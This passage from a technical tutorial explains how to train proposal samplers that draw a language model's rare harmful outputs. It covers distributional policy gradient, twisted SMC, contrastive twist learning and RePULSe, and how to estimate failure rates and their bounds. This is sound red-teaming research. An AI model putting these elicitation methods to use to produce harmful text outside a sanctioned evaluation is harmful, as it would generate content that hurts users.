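(1/Z) · average over draws y from q of w(y) · ∇ log q(y), where w(y) = σ̃(y) / q(y)

This is called the distributional policy gradient. The unknown Z changes only the size of the step. In each step, the developer draws several outputs from q, scores them with the reward model, and computes their probabilities under the model being tested. The developer then computes the weights and raises each output's log-probability in proportion to its weight. If the uniform sampler drew each of the four replies once, C would get 49% of the total weight, D 40%, B 9% and A under 2%.

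The formula resembles REINFORCE with the importance weight as the reward. Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues (2022) explain in *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models* why it is not reward maximisation. The weight w(y) depends on the sampler and falls as q(y) rises, so an output loses its advantage once the sampler produces it often enough. The average weight equals Z for every sampler that covers the target, so maximising it would not favour any of these samplers over another.

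Penalised reward maximisation has an update of almost the same form. For each draw, the reward minus the penalty is

−r(y) − (1/β) · log(q(y) / p(y)) = (1/β) · log w(y)

Both methods draw outputs from q and push on the probabilities of those outputs. The mass-covering fit multiplies the push by the output's weight, and the mode-seeking fit multiplies it by the logarithm of the weight. Suppose that a bad output makes up half of the target but the sampler produces it one time in a million. Its weight, divided by Z, is 500,000, and the natural logarithm of that is about 13. Averaged over many draws, the mass-covering push towards this output is 500,000/1,000,000 = 0.5, exactly its share of the target, while the mode-seeking push is about 13/1,000,000. The mass-covering fit therefore pushes much more strongly, on average, towards a failure that the sampler rarely produces.

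That advantage depends on the number of draws. With five draws per prompt and weights that sum to one, no draw can have a weight above 1, far short of 500,000. The output appears in only about 5 of every 1,000,000 batches, so the expected push shrinks to about 5/1,000,000. A developer who uses the mass-covering objective with only a handful of draws per prompt gets much less coverage than the formula implies.

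Parshakova and colleagues also had trouble getting the basic version to converge, probably because the sampler that supplied the draws changed at every step. They switched to drawing from a frozen copy, which they replaced only when the trained sampler did better on validation data. *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* (2020) adapts the method to pretrained language models and starts both samplers as copies of the original model.

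Their tests used strings of 30 binary digits that had to contain a particular pattern, a setting simple enough to allow exact sampling from the target distribution. The distributional policy gradient did about as well as training on those exact samples, with a cross-entropy on test data at most 2% higher. With only 500 training strings, the final sampler produced the pattern on average about 280 times as often as the initial one.

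Zhao and colleagues found a further weakness when they tried this gradient for RePULSe. If all the draws for a prompt are identical, normalising gives them equal weights that sum to one, and the update raises that output's probability regardless of its probability under the target. The next batch is then more likely to contain only that output. Subtracting the average weight from each draw's weight would stop this loop, because the weights of identical draws would become zero. Contrastive twist learning, which they chose instead, has a second term that also prevents it. The two methods performed similarly in their smallest experiment, but the distributional policy gradient did worse in the larger ones.

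### What the experiments say about the choice

Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues compared the approaches on six tasks that required GPT-2 small (117 million parameters) to write text containing a certain word, on a certain topic or with a certain sentiment. Plain REINFORCE met the requirement quickly, but the text lost much of its variety. Adding a KL penalty limited the drift from the original model, but variety still fell and training was very unstable. The distributional policy gradient stayed closer to the original model and kept more variety within and between texts.

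The theory predicts this result, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of the direction of fit, because the two methods also had different targets. The penalty weight set a soft target for the penalised method, while the requirement defined the target for the distributional method. A different penalty weight might have changed the result.

Go and colleagues built a method that separates the choice of target from the choice of divergence. It can fit any computable target under any of a broad family of divergences. Each divergence corresponds to a different way of turning the importance weight into a reward. They compared four divergences on thirteen tasks, including reducing gender bias and writing code that compiles, and none was best on every task. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, which treats the sampler and target symmetrically, often beat KL(σ‖q) by a wide margin, sometimes even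 when success was measured by KL(σ‖q) itself.

The size of the rewards helps explain that last result. For the bad output with a scaled weight of 500,000, the Jensen–Shannon reward is about 12. For an output that the target excludes, it is about −0.7, compared with zero for the mass-covering fit and minus infinity for the mode-seeking fit. A noisy estimate of the right objective can therefore produce a worse sampler than a steadier estimate of a slightly different one. However, the Jensen–Shannon reward requires an estimate of Z, because Z no longer just rescales the step. Z is hard to estimate when bad outputs are rare.

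The experiments used models with at most 1.5 billion parameters and targets that described desirable text. The ranking could differ for rare harmful outputs, but the results are a good reason not to default to KL(σ‖q) just because the goal is coverage.

### Why red teaming needs coverage

A chatbot needs only one good answer to each question, so a mode-seeking fit that finds a few excellent answers and neglects the rest may be acceptable. In red teaming, the neglected outputs are failures that remain in the model. Zhao and colleagues prefer the mass-covering fit because training can directly suppress only the bad outputs that the proposal supplies, so the proposal should supply as many kinds as possible. A collapsed sampler that produces almost nothing but C also stops finding failures once the developer has trained C out of the model. This gives a false impression of success, because D is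 as likely as before.

A mode-seeking sampler could still find the failures one after another, because RePULSe's target follows the current model and the sampler could move on to D once C is gone. This would work as long as the sampler still draws D now and then. The collapsed sampler in the table draws it once in a hundred outputs, which is probably enough. If it drew D once in ten million outputs, training would most likely never shift it towards D. Earlier failures could also return while training concentrates on later ones.

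Coverage requires extra computation. Half of the uniform sampler's draws are good or mediocre replies, which the developer must still generate, score and weight. The updates are also noisier, because a single draw with a very large weight can determine the whole step. Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues reduced this noise by subtracting a baseline, as in REINFORCE. The natural baseline is the average weight, Z. Z doesn't change as long as the target stays the same, so they could estimate it from draws collected throughout training. This makes it more accurate than a baseline that has to be re-estimated after every step.

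### The cold start

Neither reward maximisation nor distribution matching, as usually trained, can learn from a bad output until the sampler has drawn one. If the sampler starts as a copy of a well-trained model, this may take a very long time. The larger RePULSe experiments used 20,000 prompts. With five draws per prompt and a failure rate of one in a million on every prompt, a full pass would have about a 10% chance of containing a bad output. Zhao and colleagues list this as an open limitation. They expect it to be more serious for better-trained models, which give the sampler little to learn from, and note that the problem may not have shown up in their experiments because their models were small.

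The word-writing task of Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues gives some idea of how many draws training needs. The word "amazing" appeared in about one in 10,000 of GPT-2's texts, so at first only about one in forty batches of 256 would contain it. The sampler needed a million draws with the baseline before half its texts contained the word, and never reached half without the baseline at that batch size. A million draws at the starting rate would contain about a hundred examples. If the failure rate were one in a million, getting a hundred examples at the starting rate would take a hundred million draws. The actual number needed might differ a lot, since the rate rises during training and a harmful reply is more complicated to learn than a word.

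Evidence therefore supports using the baseline, but the baseline only removes noise and cannot supply the first bad output. The tilted target can help before the sampler finds a bad output, provided that mediocre outputs lead towards bad ones. One possible extension is to start with a small β and raise it as the sampler improves. Zhao and colleagues gained nothing from changing β, but their models still produced bad outputs fairly often, so the test is weak evidence about cases where bad outputs are very rare at the start.

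A developer could also start from a model with less safety training. The simplest way is to copy that model's parameters into the proposal, which helps either fit because the proposal then draws bad outputs from the start. Alternatively, the developer could leave the proposal unchanged, sample from the less safe model, h, and weight each draw y by σ̃(y)/h(y). For example, suppose h gives a harmful reply one time in ten, the model under test does so one time in a million, and harmful replies score ten points lower than good ones. At β = 2, ten harmful replies among a hundred draws from h would receive more than 99% of the total weight. The mass-covering update would then raise their probability under the proposal, even though the proposal had never produced them.

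These borrowed draws barely help the mode-seeking fit. That fit averages over the proposal's own outputs, so each borrowed draw must be weighted by q(y)/h(y). In the example, this weight is 1/100,000 for a proposal that starts as a copy of the model under test, so the update is almost zero. This seems a stronger practical argument for the mass-covering fit than the infinite penalty.

The same reasoning applies to replaying bad outputs found earlier. The developer stores each one with the probability its original sampler gave it, then recomputes the target's weight whenever the model under test changes. This takes one pass of the current model over the stored text, which uses much less compute than generating new text. Replay would help the proposal keep producing failures that the model might start producing again. It would not help find the first failure. Borrowing outputs from a less safe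 model would not help with that either if its failures differ from those of the model under test. In that case p gives the borrowed outputs almost no probability, so their weights are small unless β is large, and a large β would train the proposal to write text that the model under test would almost never produce.

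## Learning to steer from a partial output

A developer can compute an importance weight only for a finished output, but a sampler has to choose tokens one at a time. To produce bad outputs in the right proportions, the sampler has to account for how the text is likely to end even when it chooses the first token.

The reward model can score unfinished text, but the first few words of a reply usually look harmless whatever follows. Liu and colleagues point out that a partial score mostly reflects how bad the text already is. They compared two kinds of guidance for their Weighted Ensemble method, using a story prompt that led to a toxic story about once in 80,000 draws. When guided only by the scores of partial stories, the method needed an estimated 2.6 times as many samples as ordinary sampling. Two versions that used the model's internal activations early in the story and scores later needed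 about half as many as ordinary sampling. So the early text carries some information about the ending, but a scorer built for finished text extracts it poorly.

### The optimal twist function

Let φ(y) be the factor by which the target multiplies the model's probability of a finished output y. It is exp(−β r(y)) for the tilted target, and 1 or 0 for the threshold target. (The prompt x stays fixed, so the formulas leave it out.) For a partial output u, the optimal twist function ψ*(u) is the average of φ over everything the model might write if it continued from u:

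ψ*(u) = Σ p(continuation | u) · φ(u + continuation), summed over all continuations

Under the threshold target, this is simply the probability that the model, having written u, ends up with a bad output.

Suppose a model begins its reply to a prompt with "Sorry" 99% of the time and with "Sure" 1% of the time. Replies that begin with "Sorry" are bad 0.1% of the time, and those that begin with "Sure" are bad 50% of the time.

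| First token | Model p | Optimal twist ψ* | p × ψ* | Share of the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sorry" | 99% | 0.001 | 0.00099 | about 17% |
| "Sure" | 1% | 0.5 | 0.00500 | about 83% |

The products sum to 0.00599, which is Z, the model's failure rate on this prompt. The probability of "Sure" rises from 1% under the model to about 83% under the target. "Sorry" still has 17% because the model begins with it so often, so a sampler that always began with "Sure" would miss a sixth of the bad outputs. The tilted target gives nearly the same split here if β is 1, good replies score 4, and bad ones score −6.

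The same calculation works at every later token. If v is a possible next token and uv is the partial output with v added, the target's probability for v is

σ(v | u) = p(v | u) · ψ*(uv) / ψ*(u)

The denominator makes these probabilities sum to one, because the twist of a partial output is the average of the twists one token later:

ψ*(u) = Σ_v p(v | u) · ψ*(uv)

A sampler with the optimal twists could therefore draw from the target exactly, one token at a time. But computing these twists requires summing over all continuations, and Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* that GPT-2 has about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token outputs. They also point out that the optimal twist before the first token equals the failure rate. Computing the twists exactly would thus already solve the estimation problem.

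Developers therefore have to approximate. They could let the model finish each partial output many times and average φ over the results. *Contrastive Distribution Matching for Amortized Sequential Monte Carlo in Discrete Diffusion* (2026) studies this approach for diffusion models, which refine a whole sequence rather than write it from left to right. More continuations improve the estimate but require proportionally more compute, so the paper trains a network to predict the twist in a single pass. Rare failures would require even more compute. In the example, a developer would need about a thousand continuations from "Sorry" to see one bad reply, and would have to repeat this at every token.

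### Twisted sequential Monte Carlo

Zhao and colleagues' 2024 method uses learned twists, written ψ without the star, to decide which partial outputs should get more computation. It starts with K empty outputs, each with a twist of 1, and a proposal q for the next token.

1. Extend: for each partial output u, draw a next token v from q.
2. Weight: give the extended output the weight w = [p(v | u) / q(v | u)] · [ψ(uv) / ψ(u)].
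3. Resample: draw K partial outputs from the current K, with replacement and with probabilities proportional to their weights. Promising ones get copied and others disappear.
4. Repeat until the outputs are complete. At the last token, the true factor φ replaces ψ(uv), since the reward model can now score the whole text.

The estimate of Z is the product, over all the steps, of the average weight at each step. (The paper's algorithm box leaves the last step out of this product, but the equation in its text includes it.)

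Suppose K = 1,000, the proposal is the model itself and the twists are optimal. The model writes "Sorry" about 990 times and "Sure" about 10 times. The weights are 0.001 and 0.5, and their average over the 1,000 samples is about 0.00599. Resampling leaves about 165 copies of "Sorry" and 835 of "Sure". The model then finishes the replies, and about 417 of those that begin with "Sure" are bad, whereas ordinary sampling would have found about six bad replies in total. A good reply has a final weight of 0, a bad reply after "Sure" has 1/0.5 = 2, and a bad reply after "Sorry" has 1/0.001 = 1,000. The final weights average 1 in expectation, so the estimated probability of a bad reply remains about 0.00599, which is the correct value.

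The gain is larger when a failure develops in stages. If a bad output required six unlikely steps, each taken one time in ten, ordinary sampling would need about a million draws to produce one. With accurate twists and resampling after each step, a few hundred partial outputs would probably be enough, because about a tenth of them would survive each stage. But if the failure depends on one improbable token at the end, the earlier twists are all equal and resampling doesn't help.

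Copying also reduces variety, since all 835 copies of "Sure" come from ten originals. Over a long text, many outputs can end up sharing most of their words. Kim, Nam and Lee (2025), in *Improving Constrained Generation in Language Models via Self-Distilled Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, warn that a poor twist can make the set degenerate quickly in this way.

### The proposal that the twists induce

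The model is a wasteful proposal even in the example. Each of the 165 copies of "Sorry" has only a one-in-a-thousand chance of ending badly, so about 85% of runs contain no bad reply that begins with "Sorry". Those runs estimate the failure rate at about 0.005, which is 17% too low. Most of the others contain a single such reply, whose weight of 1,000 raises the estimate to about 0.011. The estimates average to the correct rate over many runs, but hardly any single run gives that rate.

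The twists can improve the proposal as well as the resampling. Zhao and colleagues show that the next weight varies least if the proposal is

q(v | u) = p(v | u) · ψ(uv) / Σ_v′ p(v′ | u) · ψ(uv′)

where v′ runs over the whole vocabulary. The weight is then the same whichever token the sampler draws:

w = Σ_v′ p(v′ | u) · ψ(uv′) / ψ(u)

With the optimal twists, this proposal matches the target exactly. Its samples would begin with "Sure" 83% of the time and would all be bad replies, whichever opening they had, so every run would give the correct estimate. Using the exact formula for the last token would require scoring the text with the reward model once for every token in the vocabulary, so Zhao and colleagues use a learned twist there too and correct for it in the final weight. In their test on toxic stories, resampling made little difference once the proposal used the twists.

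### Why wrong twists don't bias the estimate

Learned twists are never exact, but errors in them don't bias the estimate of Z. Without resampling, the weights along one output multiply to

[p(y) / q(y)] · ψ(y₁) · [ψ(y₁y₂) / ψ(y₁)] · … · [φ(y) / ψ(y₁ … y_T₋₁)] = p(y) · φ(y) / q(y)

Every twist appears once in the numerator and once in the denominator, so the twists cancel and leave the ordinary importance weight, which averages to Z. Resampling preserves this average in expectation. If the average weight at a step is m, a partial output with weight w receives w/m copies on average, and each copy then has weight m, so its expected contribution is still w.

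Suppose the learned twists are 0.01 for "Sorry", which is ten times too high, and 0.1 for "Sure", which is five times too low. With the model as the proposal, the first average weight is 0.0109, and resampling leaves about 908 copies of "Sorry" and 92 of "Sure". Bad replies now get final weights of 100 and 10, and the final average is about 0.55. The product is again 0.00599, but the developer loses precision because more of the computation goes to replies that rarely end badly.

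This guarantee fails if a twist is zero for a partial output that could still lead to a low-reward output, because resampling then permanently removes that partial output. *Grammar Control for Language Learning with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) rules this out by allowing a zero only where every completion would also get zero. The guarantee covers only Z, and the sampled outputs still have the small-sample bias of self-normalised weights, as *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) notes.

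### Contrastive twist learning

The twists still have to come from somewhere. Zhao and colleagues train them by comparing two distributions over partial outputs of the same length. One is σ(u), the probability that an output drawn from the target begins with u. The other comes from the current twists:

π(u) = p(u) · ψ(u) / Z_ψ, where Z_ψ = Σ_u p(u) · ψ(u)

If π matches σ at every length, the twists are optimal up to a constant factor, which does not matter. The method minimises KL(σ‖π) at each length separately. Written out, this divergence is

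KL(σ‖π) = Σ_u σ(u) · log[σ(u) / p(u)] − Σ_u σ(u) · log ψ(u) + log Z_ψ

The first sum does not involve the twists. To reduce the other two terms, the parameters should move in the direction

average over u from σ of ∇ log ψ(u) − ∇ log Z_ψ

The gradient of log Z_ψ is also an average:

∇ log Z_ψ = (1/Z_ψ) · Σ_u p(u) · ψ(u) · ∇ log ψ(u) = average over u from π of ∇ log ψ(u)

The full update is therefore

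(average over u from σ of ∇ log ψ(u)) − (average over u from π of ∇ log ψ(u))

The positive term raises the twists of partial outputs that are common under the target, and the negative term lowers the twists of partial outputs that are common under the current guess. If the twists for "Sorry" and "Sure" start equal, π is the same as the model. The push on log ψ("Sure") is then 0.83 − 0.01 = 0.82, and "Sorry" gets an equal push downwards. The pushes stop when "Sure" has probability 0.83 under π.

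Zhao and colleagues chose this direction of the divergence because it is mass-covering. If the twist value of a partial output is too low, resampling may discard that output, and later steps cannot recover it.

Both averages need approximate samples. For the positive term, the developer generates finished outputs, weights them with the true factor φ, and truncates each one at every length. For the negative term, the developer can use the same draws but weight the partial outputs with the current twists. Only the positive term uses the reward model, and this becomes a problem when none of the draws is bad.

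### Making the proposal a language model

In 2024, Zhao and colleagues built the twist either as a small addition to the network of the model under test or as a separate language model. The separate model has more capacity than the small addition, but it has to run alongside the original at every token because the proposal multiplies the two models' outputs.

For RePULSe, Zhao and colleagues reversed the construction. They train the proposal q directly as a language model and define the twist as a ratio for each token:

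ψ(uv) = q(v | u) / p(v | u)

The developer can now generate text from q alone. A single pass of the model under test over the finished text then gives p for every token, and dividing gives all the twists. A reply of 100 tokens takes 100 passes through q and one through the model under test, instead of 100 through each. Capacity is also no longer a concern, because all of q is trainable.

These ratios are also called twists, but they differ from the twists defined earlier. When q matches the target, each ratio equals ψ*(uv)/ψ*(u), the factor by which the latest token changes the optimal twist. The running product of the ratios therefore serves as the optimal twist. In the example, the ratio is about 83 for "Sure" and 2 for a bad continuation after it. For "Sorry" it is about 0.17, and then 1,000 for a bad continuation. The product for each full output is about 167, which is 1/Z.

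Using that running product as the twist, with q as the proposal, would make every weight before the last token exactly 1, so resampling would have no effect on which outputs are favored. RePULSe therefore samples whole outputs from q and weights them once at the end. This means it cannot drop an unpromising output halfway, which matters more when q is far from the target. The 2024 test on toxic stories suggests that little is lost if the proposal is good.

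### Equal on average to the distributional policy gradient

With this definition, contrastive twist learning has the same expected update as the distributional policy gradient, which raises the log-probability of each draw in proportion to its importance weight. The model under test stays fixed while the developer updates the proposal, so ∇ log ψ(uv) equals ∇ log q(v | u). The distribution in the negative term becomes

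π(uv) = p(u) · q(v | u)

That is, the model under test writes everything up to the last token, and the proposal writes the last token. The negative term is then zero on average, because for any u

Σ_v q(v | u) · ∇ log q(v | u) = ∇ Σ_v q(v | u) = ∇ 1 = 0

Only the positive term remains, and it is the distributional policy gradient.

In practice, the developer estimates both terms from the same few draws, and the negative term is not zero for any particular batch. Suppose an output is a single token, C or D. The target gives each a probability of 50%, but the proposal produces C 97% of the time. The developer draws five outputs and normalises their weights. The table shows how much each method changes the log-odds of D against C with a step size of 1.

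| Five draws | How often | Distributional policy gradient | Contrastive twist learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| All C | 86% | −0.03 | 0 |
| Four C, one D | 13% | +0.86 | +0.69 |
| Average over all batches | | +0.10 | +0.10 |

The two methods give the same average push, as expected from the algebra. With exact averages over the target, the push would be 0.47, but normalising over five draws weakens it equally for both methods. When all the draws are C, the policy gradient reinforces C, so it moves the wrong way in 86% of batches. Contrastive twist learning changes nothing in those batches, because both sets of weights sum to one over identical draws and the two terms cancel.

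The feedback loop that Zhao and colleagues describe therefore comes from noise. The policy gradient drifts towards whatever the proposal already writes, and only an occasional large correction reverses the drift. During an unlucky stretch without one, D becomes rarer, so the next correction takes longer to arrive. Optimisers such as Adam, which divide each step by the recent size of the gradient, could make the drift worse by enlarging the small wrong steps between corrections.

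The same cancellation can happen at individual tokens even when the five replies are not identical. If five different replies share their first three tokens, the contrastive terms cancel at those three positions. The policy gradient would reinforce the shared opening whether or not the target favours it. Shared openings are far more common than identical replies, so they may explain more of why the policy gradient did worse in the larger experiments.

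Zhao and colleagues offer a speculative explanation, comparing the negative term to the baseline in REINFORCE. They add that when q matches the target, the two contrastive terms cancel for every draw. This is true for the first token but not in general for later ones, because π takes the preceding text from the model under test. In the example, even with a perfect proposal, π would put 99% of its weight on replies that begin with "Sorry", compared with 17% for the target. Some noise therefore remains even at the optimum. The cancellation also does not repair a proposal that has already collapsed, because a batch of identical draws does not change it.

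### Twists for outputs that are rare

Kim and colleagues tested contrastive twist learning on a target that the model rarely reaches. They used TinyStories-33M, a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories, and multiplied the probability of each story by the tenth power of a classifier's toxicity probability. Drawing stories from the model and accepting each with probability equal to that factor gave exact samples from the target, but only 0.06% of stories were accepted. With so few accepted stories, a small twist network learned poorly.

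To remedy this, they alternate between training the story model on the outputs of twisted SMC and learning new twists for the retrained model. Retraining moves the model towards the target, so they multiply φ by the ratio of the original model's probability to the retrained model's to keep the target unchanged. KL(σ‖q) fell modestly, from 7.97 to 7.03 after one round and to 7.02 after two. At a divergence of 7, the proposal still gives a typical target output only about a thousandth of the probability it should have. However, the samples became more toxic with each round, and they compared well with two standard fine-tuning methods on toxicity and variety together.

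Yang and colleagues see the cold start as the main weakness of twist training. Their method also uses a language model as the proposal, but they train it with a differentiable stand-in for the event, which gives a gradient even when no draw contains the event. For events defined by the presence of certain tokens, with probabilities between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, including training. A differentiable stand-in is easy to build for a token's presence but harder to build for harm, and a poor one would lead the proposal to the wrong outputs.

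Liu and colleagues compare their method with twisted SMC. On the story prompt described above, twisted SMC's average estimate was within about 10% of the reference rate. This agreement is partly luck, because the estimates varied between runs by about three times their average, so even the average of 40 runs is uncertain by about half. The reference rate is also imprecise because it is based on about 13 toxic stories in a million.

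They then reused samples from a different story prompt after loosening the definition of toxicity. Twisted SMC's error grew from 7.5% to 61%, because twists learned for the stricter definition steer sampling away from outputs that are toxic only under the looser one. A developer who changes the reward model or the threshold will probably need to retrain the twists.

Twisted SMC did much worse on Llama-3.1-8B. Liu and colleagues tested prompts from three categories of harm, on which the model failed 2.6%, 3.8% and 0.25% of the time. The estimates of these rates were too low by 54%, 79% and 100%. The sampler produced bad outputs 1.6%, 1.2% and 0% of the time, less often than the untouched model. There were only five runs, and an unbiased method can still give low estimates in most runs. The budget was also only 1,024 samples. At a failure rate of 0.25%, that many ordinary draws would contain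 two or three bad outputs, which is very little to learn a twist from. The result is weak evidence about well-trained twists on large models, but it shows that a badly trained twist can make bad outputs rarer than they would be without one.

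## Estimating how often the model fails

For the threshold target, the normalising constant adds up the model's probabilities of all its bad outputs, which makes it the failure rate on prompt x:

Z = Σ_y p(y | x) · 1[r(x, y) < η]

With K draws y₁ to y_K from the proposal, a tester can estimate it as

Ẑ = (1/K) · Σᵢ [p(yᵢ | x) / q(yᵢ | x)] · 1[r(x, yᵢ) < η]

Unlike a self-normalised average, this estimate has no small-sample bias, because it divides by K and not by a sum of random weights.

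If the model fails once in 10,000 draws, a test of 10,000 ordinary draws contains one failure on average, with a standard deviation of about one, so the relative standard error is about 100%. Suppose a proposal instead produces failures half the time, with the different failures in the same proportions as under the model. Each failure then has weight 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. A hundred draws contain about 50 failures, with a standard deviation of five, so the estimate is 0.0001 with a relative standard error of about 10%. Ordinary sampling would need a million draws to reach the same relative error.

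The proposal doesn't have to produce bad outputs very often. If a share a of its K draws are bad, and in the right proportions, the relative error is √((1 − a)/(aK)). With a at 10%, a hundred draws give a relative error of 30%. Getting the proportions right is much harder and affects the error much more.

### Failures that the proposal misses

Suppose that 40% of the model's failures are insults and 60% are dangerous advice, but the proposal has learned to produce only the insults. Half its draws are insults, sampled in proportion to their probability under the model, and the rest are good replies. Each insult has weight 0.00004/0.5 = 0.00008, so a hundred draws give an estimate of 0.00004, again with an apparent error of about 10%. The tester would report 0.4 failures per 10,000 replies when the true rate is 1 per 10,000. More draws would reduce the apparent error but would not correct the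 estimate.

A language model gives every string some probability, so the estimate is still technically unbiased. Suppose the proposal produces dangerous advice once in a million draws. Each such draw has weight 0.00006/0.000001 = 60. Out of 10,000 tests with a hundred draws each, about 9,999 contain no dangerous advice and give roughly 0.00004. The remaining one gives about 0.6, which is 6,000 times too high. The average over all the tests is correct, but a single test will almost always give an estimate that is too low.

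### Effective sample size

The usual check on importance weights is the effective sample size (ESS), the same measure that earlier gave the value of 1,000 draws from each sampler, now computed from the draws themselves:

ESS = (Σᵢ wᵢ)² / Σᵢ wᵢ²

If m draws have the same weight and the others have none, the effective sample size (ESS) is m. If one draw has nearly all the weight, the ESS is close to 1. A low ESS indicates that a few draws determine the estimate.

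A high ESS is much weaker evidence, because the formula uses only the weights of outputs that the proposal has drawn. In the example, the proposal with the right proportions and the one that misses the dangerous advice both have an ESS of about 50 from a hundred draws. The second proposal's ESS would drop to about 1 if it drew a piece of dangerous advice, but by then the tester would already know about the gap. Replacing the sums in the formula with exact averages over that proposal gives an ESS of about 0.0003 for the hundred draws.

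The ESS is better at detecting many small errors. An output's weight is the product of one ratio per token, and Yang and colleagues warn that modest errors at single tokens can build up over a long text. If the logarithm of each token's ratio varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.2, a thousand draws are equivalent to about 18 draws from the target distribution when outputs are 100 tokens long, and to less than one when they are 200 tokens long.

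Yang and colleagues use the ESS while training their proposal, to adjust a penalty that keeps the proposal close to the original model. They judge the finished estimates by a different measure, the distance from the true rate, in orders of magnitude, within which 95% of repeated estimates fall. They avoid average squared error because it depends on rare, very large errors, such as the one behind the estimate of 0.6 above, which a finite set of runs may not include. However, their measure requires knowing the true rate, so it can validate a method but not an estimate of an unknown rate.

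Mixing the model under test into the proposal limits the weights. If one output in ten comes from the model, no weight can exceed 10. Angell and colleagues mix at every token instead, which gives a much looser limit (10¹⁰⁰ for a 100-token output if the model has the same one-tenth share at each token). Neither method solves the problem of missed failures. If ten of every hundred outputs come from the model, dangerous advice that the learned sampler misses turns up about as often as it would in ten ordinary draws.

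A more informative check uses bad outputs from another source, such as user reports or a proposal trained differently. The tester computes p(y)/q(y) for each output. In the example, the ratio is 0.00008 for an insult and 60 for dangerous advice, so a single outside example of dangerous advice is enough to show that q undersamples it.

### Bounds on log Z

Zhao and colleagues made a measurement out of this idea in 2024. For a single draw, the importance weight is w(y) = Z · σ(y)/q(y). Taking logarithms and averaging, first over the proposal and then over the target, gives

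average over q of log w(y) = log Z − KL(q‖σ)

average over σ of log w(y) = log Z + KL(σ‖q)

KL divergences are never negative, so the first average is at most log Z and the second is at least log Z. With more draws, both bounds get tighter. The lower bound becomes the average of

log[(w(y₁) + … + w(y_K)) / K]

with all K outputs drawn from the proposal. The upper bound has the same formula, but one of the K outputs is an exact draw from the target.

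The exact draw is necessary because the proposal's samples contain no evidence about the outputs it fails to produce. Picking an approximate target sample from the proposal's draws, in proportion to their weights, would take less effort, but that sample would also be an insult, and the two bounds would agree on the wrong value.

In the example, the true log Z is −9.21 (using natural logarithms). With a hundred draws, the proposal with the right proportions gives bounds that differ by about 0.01. The proposal that misses the dangerous advice gives a lower bound of about −10.13 and an upper bound of about −4.35, which correspond to failure rates of 0.00004 and 0.013. This large gap appears only if the exact draws include some dangerous advice. A single exact draw has a 40% chance of being an insult, which would not reveal the gap, but the chance that five exact draws are all insults is about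 1%.

The general way to get an exact draw is to sample from the model until it fails, which takes 10,000 ordinary draws on average here. Five exact draws would take about 50,000 ordinary ones, and counting the failures in those would already estimate the rate to within about 45%. So the upper bound is mostly useful for testing methods on failures that are rare but still findable. Some targets allow a faster method, but a specific rare failure does not. For example, if the task is to write text that leads into a given ending, researchers can let the model write both parts and then treat the ending as given, which makes the first part an exact draw.

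With a threshold target, a batch that contains no bad output has an average weight of zero, and the logarithm of that average is minus infinity. The lower bound is therefore usable only when K is large enough that such batches practically never occur.

Twisted SMC uses its own estimate of Z in place of the average weight. To compute the upper bound, the sampler has to keep the exact draw through every round of copying. If the two bounds are close, an output picked by weight from the K draws has nearly the target distribution, because the gap between the bounds is at least the sum of the KL divergences, in both directions, between that output's distribution and the target.

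The bounds also make it possible to score any proposal whose probabilities are computable. With a large K, the bounds pin down log Z. Rearranging the two single-draw equations then gives the divergences:

KL(q‖σ) = log Z − average over q of log w(y)

KL(σ‖q) = average over σ of log w(y) − log Z

Again, only the second one needs exact draws, and only the second one is large when the proposal misses a common kind of failure.

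### The 2024 experiments

Zhao and colleagues tested their methods on small models, so these are early results. In the first experiment, TinyStories-33M continued the opening "Once upon a time, there was a", and a story counted as bad if a toxicity classifier gave it more than a 99% chance of being toxic. Drawing a single exact sample from the bad stories could take hundreds of thousands of attempts.

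Plain importance sampling with the model as its own proposal generally drew no toxic story, so it gave no useful lower bound. Twisted SMC with the same proposal reached tight bounds, but only after many draws. Both methods reached tight bounds with orders of magnitude fewer draws when the proposal used the learned twists. The twists were trained on approximate target samples, which shows that training can succeed in at least one case where exact samples are very rare.

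The second set of experiments compared six ways of training a proposal. Two train the proposal directly. The distributional policy gradient gives a mass-covering fit, and PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, is used here for a mode-seeking fit. The other four, including contrastive twist learning, train twists, which then define the proposal. Soft Q-learning trains each twist to agree with the average of the twists one token later. SIXO trains a classifier to distinguish the target's partial outputs from the model's, and FUDGE trains one to predict from a partial output whether the finished text will meet the condition.

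The experiments used three tasks. For the stories, the target was the model's probability multiplied by the classifier's probability of toxicity, which gives a smoother training signal than a threshold. For the reviews, GPT2-Medium continued the prompt "I bought this", and the target favoured one-star reviews in the same way. For infilling, the TinyStories model had to write 15 tokens to lead into a given 10-token ending, and the scores are averages over 2,000 endings.

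| Method | Stories KL(q‖σ) | Stories KL(σ‖q) | Reviews KL(q‖σ) | Reviews KL(σ‖q) | Infilling KL(q‖σ) | Infilling KL(σ‖q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive twist learning | 1.11 | 1.07 | 0.55 | 0.47 | 23.93 | 8.87 |
| Soft Q-learning | 1.52 | 1.42 | 0.94 | 0.81 | 31.35 | 14.96 |
| SIXO | 1.71 | 1.98 | 0.73 | 0.59 | 20.34 | 7.43 |
| FUDGE | 3.24 | 2.00 | 1.01 | 0.77 | 60.93 | 19.85 |
| Distributional policy gradient | 1.09 | 1.12 | 0.72 | 0.57 | 13.27 | 4.90 |
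| PPO | 0.98 | 1.32 | 1.04 | 0.87 | 19.37 | 14.07 |

On the toxic stories, PPO had the lowest KL(q‖σ) and contrastive twist learning the lowest KL(σ‖q), as expected from what each method minimises. But the differences are small. For example, KL(σ‖q) was 1.12 ± 0.03 for the distributional policy gradient and 1.07 ± 0.02 for contrastive twist learning. As a rule of thumb, the number of draws that importance sampling needs grows exponentially with KL(σ‖q). The resulting factor is about 3 for contrastive twist learning and about 4 for PPO, so either could be used to estimate a failure rate on this task.

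The methods differ much more on infilling, where the same rule gives a factor of about 130 for the distributional policy gradient and about 1.3 million for PPO. In this task the mass-covering methods could learn from exact target samples, whereas PPO learns only from its own output. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the distributional policy gradient may be preferable when exact samples are available and contrastive twist learning when they are not. The evidence for preferring contrastive twist learning comes mostly from the review task, because the two methods barely differ on the toxic stories.

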